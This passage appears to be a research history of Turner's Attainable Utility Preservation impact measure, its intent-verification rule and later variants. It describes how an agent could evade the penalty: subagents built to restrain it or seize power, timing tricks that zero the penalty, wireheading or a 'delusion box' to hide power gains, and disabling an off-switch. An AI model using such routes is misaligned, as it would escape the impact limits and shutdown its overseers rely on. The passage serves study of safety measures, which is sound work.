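Suppose the paperclip agent has made ten clips and run out of wire. If it does nothing, the total stays at ten. Its only other option is to create a subagent that will deliver one more clip and do many other things. This raises the total to eleven, so the action passes the test. The test does not measure the subagent's other effects, so the ordinary penalty has to prevent them.

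Turner expected that breaking the subagent's creation into small steps would expose some wasted effort, such as an instruction not to help too much. The commenter replied that the agent could instead build something that does one slightly helpful thing, with no instruction to hold back. Turner agreed that it was an open question whether suitable small steps always exist. He still thought that some version of intent verification would work, because a step taken to avoid the penalty would probably be less helpful than the most helpful action available. This argument does not apply to the case of the missing wire, where creating the subagent is the most helpful action left.

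The commenter also imagined a subagent that has no impact measure but limits itself because it infers that the first agent would not otherwise be allowed to create it. The first agent would not need a separate, wasteful step to restrain it. Turner found this interesting but gave only a preliminary answer. He said that creating agents that share one's goals is useful for almost any goal, so the AUP agent might incur a smaller penalty by doing the job itself. He also said that its reluctance to provoke a shutdown might discourage it from creating the subagent.

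### Cohen's challenge

Michael Cohen asked what AUP would accomplish without intent verification. In his example, the AUP agent persuades its operator to run code that creates a new agent. The new agent takes over the world, gives the AUP agent high reward and keeps the AUP agent's ability to achieve other goals about the same. Turner doubted that this ability could stay about the same, because a takeover would give the AUP agent a more stable existence and so help it with nearly every goal. He said intent verification was meant to handle the case where that stability lasted only while the agent pursued its actual objective.

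Cohen wanted to leave intent verification out of the argument for a moment. He thought it would probably be enough for safe advanced AI by itself, so calling its combination with AUP safe said little about AUP. Turner replied that he was not appealing to a black box, since his post gave a mathematical criterion for intent verification, and Cohen apologized.

The criterion is much weaker than Cohen supposed. In the factory example, it allows the first step towards seizing control and would allow the next 19 as well, because each brings the maximizer closer to the factories. Intent verification removes only the steps that would be useless to an unpenalized maximizer. The penalty has to stop the useful ones, and without the penalty the agent could take over.

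Turner answered Cohen's question about the penalty by saying that an agent without intent verification would exploit the structure of the design, not the idea of attainable utility itself. By structure he meant features such as the particular comparison with inaction and the treatment of the agent as a fixed entity with its own inputs and outputs. He promised a fuller explanation in later writing.

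Cohen also asked for a more rigorous argument. He had once felt sure that an early version of his own design was safe, until he found a counterexample. When he tried to list every assumption behind his argument, he discovered some he had not known he was making. A commenter on Turner's original post similarly complained that when someone described a case that seemed wrong, Turner would name another part of the design that handled it. The commenter wanted an argument covering all possible cases, because failing to think of a bad case did not show that none existed.

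## AUP after 2018 without intent verification

Turner and his co-authors published two papers on AUP in 2020, and neither uses intent verification. In February 2020, Turner also proposed a version of AUP for much more capable agents. It penalizes an agent for making its own goal more attainable, which intent verification had required every action to do.

### A simpler penalty

In *Conservative Agency* (2019), published in 2020 as *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli adapted AUP to standard reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards. They expected designers to make mistakes in the reward function and correct them later, so they wanted an agent that would stay able to pursue the corrected goal.

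In this setting the primary goal is a reward function $R$, which scores each action in each state. $Q_R(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then acts optimally for $R$, with each later step discounted by a factor $\gamma$. The designers supply a finite list of auxiliary reward functions $R_i$, and the agent maximizes

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\big|Q_{R_i}(s,a)-Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}$$

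The denominator serves the same purpose as ImpactUnit, and $\lambda$ serves the same purpose as $N$, except that a larger $\lambda$ makes the agent more cautious. The paper's version drops the epoch and the running total of past penalties. Turner told Cohen that it therefore lacks some desirable properties of the 2018 design, and that he had never claimed it was safe for advanced AI.

The experiments used five gridworlds similar to the 2018 ones. The agent was meant to avoid wedging a crate in a corner (Options), bumping into a person (Damage), disabling the off-switch (Correction), putting a rescued vase back on the belt (Offset) and blocking a pallet on its way to a person (Interference). It trained for 6,000 episodes of at most 20 steps, with 30 randomly generated auxiliary reward functions, $\gamma=0.996$ and $\lambda=0.67$. A version that also planned nine steps ahead got the best outcome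 in all five worlds. An ordinary learner with no penalty failed Options, Damage and Correction.

Turner and colleagues also changed one design choice at a time. An agent penalized only for decreases in attainable utility disabled the off-switch, because staying on does not decrease attainable utility. An agent that compared the world with one in which it had never acted put the vase back on the belt.

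The AUP agent that learned without planning failed Correction because it compared disabling the switch with idling for only one step. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives 1 for every step the agent stays on. Disabling the switch now is worth $1/(1-\gamma)=250$, and idling for one step before disabling it is worth 249, so the agent registers a change of only 1. The planning agent's comparison has it idle long enough to be shut off, so it registers the full loss.

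None of these worlds gives an agent a reason to prepare early for a later penalty, so the results don't show whether AUP still needed intent verification. In Options, intent verification would have done harm. Turner explained in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the safe route, which goes round the crate, is slightly longer than the one that pushes the crate into the corner. On a grid, any longer route includes at least one move away from the goal. Since later rewards count for less, that move leaves an unpenalized maximizer worse off than idling would, so it fails the test, as the coffee robot's sidestep did.

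### SafeLife

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, took AUP to SafeLife, a game in which cells on a large grid live or die according to how many live neighbors they have. They dropped the denominator and averaged the penalty over the auxiliary goals. The main experiments had only one auxiliary goal, $R_1$, so the agent maximized

$$R(s,a)-\lambda\,\big|Q_{R_1}(s,a)-Q_{R_1}(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

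The auxiliary reward $R_1$ was learned rather than designed by hand. The agent explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress its observations into one number, which served as the reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning how attainable this reward was, and 3.9 million steps learning its task with the penalty applied, while the penalty's weight $\lambda$ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

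The tasks rewarded the agent for building patterns of gray cells or removing red ones. Green cells did not affect the reward, and the side-effect score measured how much the agent disturbed them. The table compares AUP with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, run without a penalty.

| Task | AUP's side effects relative to PPO | AUP's reward relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
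| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns, new yellow cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About equal |

A cruder penalty, applied for every cell that differed from its initial state, led to fewer side effects than AUP in two of the tasks. But the agent earned less reward with it in every task, and usually none when yellow cells kept appearing. Turner and colleagues were surprised that four or eight auxiliary goals worked less well than one. When they raised the final $\lambda$ well above 0.5, the agent stopped moving.

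These are good results for ordinary side effects, but they are little evidence about gaming, because nobody would expect an agent at this level to build a machine that detects which goal it is pursuing.

### Penalizing gains in the primary goal

Turner returned to such machines in February 2020, imagining an agent that could work out optimal behavior instantly and whose only auxiliary goal was survival. The agent gets 1 point for each step it remains switched on. Its ability to survive seems a good proxy for power, since hoarding resources or taking over the world would also make it better able to survive. But the agent could still use observational wireheading to keep its measured ability to survive constant, and so gain any amount of power without a penalty.

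In 2018 Turner had relied on intent verification to prevent this. Now he changed the auxiliary goal to $R$ itself. He reasoned that an agent that maximizes $R$ seeks power to get more $R$, and that becoming better able to get $R$ makes $R$ more attainable. The agent actually maximizes $R_{\text{AUP}}$, which is $R$ minus a penalty, so the most it can attain on $R_{\text{AUP}}$ never exceeds the most it can attain on $R$.

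Some adjustments followed. Turner left the immediate reward out of the comparison, because otherwise the agent would pay for every paperclip it made. He stopped penalizing decreases, so that the agent could follow a modest plan that left it less able to maximize $R$. He also changed the denominator to the loss from idling for one step, because a superintelligent agent might be able to attain nearly everything from almost any position, and the raw differences would then be tiny. The result, his equation 5, has this penalty:

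$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\big(\mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s_a)]-\mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s_\varnothing)],\,0\big)}{V^*_R(s)-Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)}$$

$V^*_R(s)$ is the most the agent can expect to attain on $R$ from state $s$, and $s_a$ and $s_\varnothing$ are the states that follow the action and the null action. If the denominator is zero, doing nothing is optimal, so the agent does nothing.

An example shows how differently this and intent verification treat an agent. Suppose a paperclip agent has a discount factor of 0.9 and could attain a value of 10 by seizing factories. Idling for a step leaves its situation unchanged, so $Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)=0.9\times10=9$ and the denominator is 1. Let $\lambda$ be 1, and apply the 2018 comparison to $Q^*_R$.

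| Action | Reward now | Attainable $R$ afterwards | $Q^*_R$ | Intent verification | Penalty in equation 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 9 | Always allowed | 0 |
| Make a clip in one step | 0.5 | 10 | 9.5 | Passes | 0 |
| Start seizing the factories | 0 | 11.1 | 10 | Passes | 1.1 |
| Build a device with no use for $R$ | 0 | 10 | 9 | Forbidden | 0 |
| Lock itself out of the factories | 0 | 8 | 7.2 | Forbidden | 0 |

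Intent verification allows the agent to start seizing the factories but forbids it to lock itself out. Equation 5 instead penalizes starting to seize the factories and allows the agent to lock itself out, which addresses Armstrong's complaint that intent verification would block honest restraint. An action can pass intent verification and also avoid the penalty in equation 5 only if it immediately earns more reward than doing nothing. In this example, the only such action is making a clip in one step.

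Most useful work takes longer, and equation 5 penalizes it. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for making a single clip, which takes five actions, and the reward arrives on the last one. Each of the first four actions brings the clip closer and so makes $R$ more attainable, at a penalty of about $1.1\lambda$. After discounting, the clip is worth 0.66 and the penalties add up to $3.8\lambda$. The agent will make the clip only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.17.

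Turner checked equation 5 in the Correction gridworld. The older learning agent disabled its off-switch whenever $\lambda$ was 1 or less, and the new one did so only when $\lambda$ was 0.125 or less. But an agent in Correction can't reach its goal without disabling the switch, so the test can't distinguish an agent that avoids gaining power from one that the penalty deters from doing any work.

Victoria Krakovna, who had developed relative reachability, raised this concern in the comments. She suspected that an equation 5 agent would either do nothing or simply maximize its reward, depending on $\lambda$. She wanted a test in which an agent could put a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world, put it there while taking over the world, or do nothing. She also doubted that all catastrophes involve gaining power. If an agent's job is to design viruses, equation 5 would penalize it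 for reading biology textbooks but not for letting a virus escape.

Another researcher, Rohin Shah, did not see what it could mean to optimize for something without becoming more able to optimize for it. Turner gave the example of a factory manager who must make many paperclips this month but will lose the job if production capacity goes up. Shah asked whether the manager could repair a broken machine or make the staff work longer hours. Turner thought these were good questions. He later granted that Shah and others had given good arguments that his equations did not work as well as he wanted, though he still suspected that a better version of the idea existed.

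### The subagent problem

Turner listed a problem that equation 5 leaves open. Armstrong had pointed out to him privately that the penalty is zero whenever the agent takes the null action. The agent could therefore build a subagent that maximizes $R$ in the world and keeps the agent idle, after which the agent would incur no further penalty.

The agent still has to build the subagent without incurring a large penalty, and Armstrong did this with a trick that Turner credited to Ofer. Suppose the work takes ten turns. The agent programs the subagent to restrain the agent for one turn before maximizing $R$ if the work finishes on time, and to start maximizing $R$ immediately if it finishes a turn late. Without a pause, the subagent is ready for turn 11, restrains the agent that turn and starts on $R$ at turn 12. With one pause, it is ready a turn later and also starts on $R$ at turn 12. Working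 and pausing leave $R$ equally attainable, so the difference in equation 5 is zero at every turn.

This is a new form of Ofer's 2018 delay device. Intent verification forbids actions that tie with doing nothing, but equation 5 does not penalize them.

Armstrong later described the problem more generally, saying that an agent can undermine AUP if it can arbitrarily restrict its own future actions, because those restrictions change what counts as attainable. Turner basically agreed, and wondered whether some design could remove the incentive to do this. Armstrong then wrote a series of posts about subagents and impact measures, and Krakovna mentioned that he was also working on gridworlds to demonstrate the problem. Turner cited the series when he acknowledged that random auxiliary goals have a similar weakness, because an agent could hold them all constant with a "delusion box" and gain power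 without a penalty.

He did not think the subagent problem doomed AUP. He said people had announced fatal flaws before, and these had turned out to be design choices he could fix. He accepted that none of his other improvements had solved this one, but took that as only weak evidence that it was harder.

### Why Turner dropped the rule

Turner is not known to have explained why he dropped intent verification, but his remarks about the 2018 design as a whole suggest possible reasons. When he introduced the first paper, he said that his original post had tried to cover too much too quickly and that few readers had grasped its core idea. In February 2020 he wrote that the post's complicated formalism had consistently obscured that idea. He added that his new equations were meant to eliminate a wide class of problems while making the measure less strict.

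He had not rejected the rule when he wrote the first paper, since he still cited intent verification in his later exchange with Cohen as the defense against an agent that exploits the structure of the penalty. The most likely reason he left it out is that the paper concerned small agents that could not attempt this. The extra computation is a poor explanation, because the learning agent already kept a separate set of $Q$ values for each of its 30 auxiliary goals and would have needed only one more set, for $R$.

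By 2020 intent verification was also less necessary. Turner had introduced it in response to Armstrong's first subagent scheme, and he now expected the switch to $R$ as the auxiliary goal to rule out tricks of that kind. Keeping the rule would have left the agent very few unpenalized actions, because it would have had to make $R$ more attainable at every step and been penalized for doing so. This explanation is an inference from how the two designs fit together, and Turner may have had other reasons for dropping the rule.

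Intent verification does not appear in Turner's later account of AUP. He discussed AUP at length on the AXRP podcast without mentioning the rule. His thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), presents AUP through the gridworld and Game of Life experiments.

### AUP since 2020

Turner had become less hopeful about AUP for advanced AI by the time of the AXRP interview. He expected competing companies to keep raising the amount of impact they allowed, and he thought there was probably no clean way to stop a utility maximizer from seeking power. He would not call a sufficiently capable AUP agent corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it. He still saw some chance of finding a measure that would penalize an agent for greatly increasing its ability to achieve its main goal but not for making widgets. Equation 5 is based on this idea, and a rule that every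 action must increase this ability would not fit with it.

He later added a disclaimer to his AUP posts because they treat reward functions as specifying goals, which he had come to regard as a seriously damaging misconception. In his later view, reward is a signal that strengthens or weakens patterns of behavior during training, and a trained system need not want it. The SafeLife penalty can still shape what an agent learns, but equation 5 was supposed to work because the agent wants $R$. Intent verification needs an agent that explicitly calculates how attainable its goal is and obeys the result, and training with a penalty does not guarantee that an agent will do either. The disclaimer does not propose a replacement test.

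*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the AUP penalty to let weaker AI overseers restrain a stronger agent. Its decision rule has no separate test of whether an action helps the agent's task.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses an AUP penalty as one of five terms in an agent's objective. The agent maximizes a weighted sum of deference to a human, access to the off-switch, truthfulness, low impact and usefulness. The weights are far enough apart that no gain in usefulness can make up for a violation of the other four. The AUP penalty is the low-impact term, and because the agent can't observe the whole world, the penalty averages over the states the agent considers possible. At first the penalty compared the agent's beliefs after an action with its beliefs before it. In the version published in February 2026,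 Nayebi changed the comparison to what the agent would expect after doing nothing for a step, so that changes already under way would not count as its impact.

Like intent verification, one of Nayebi's conditions compares every move with a null action. It forbids any move that would raise the expected loss of human control above the level expected from doing nothing. The condition measures human control instead of the task progress that Turner's rule measured, so it allows useless steps that leave that control intact. Nayebi handles subagents separately by requiring any agent that the first one creates to inherit all five terms. He proved bounds on how often such agents would violate the safety conditions, but these bounds do not cover an agent whose values an attacker has overwritten. He also proved that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent with overwritten values will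 ever misbehave.
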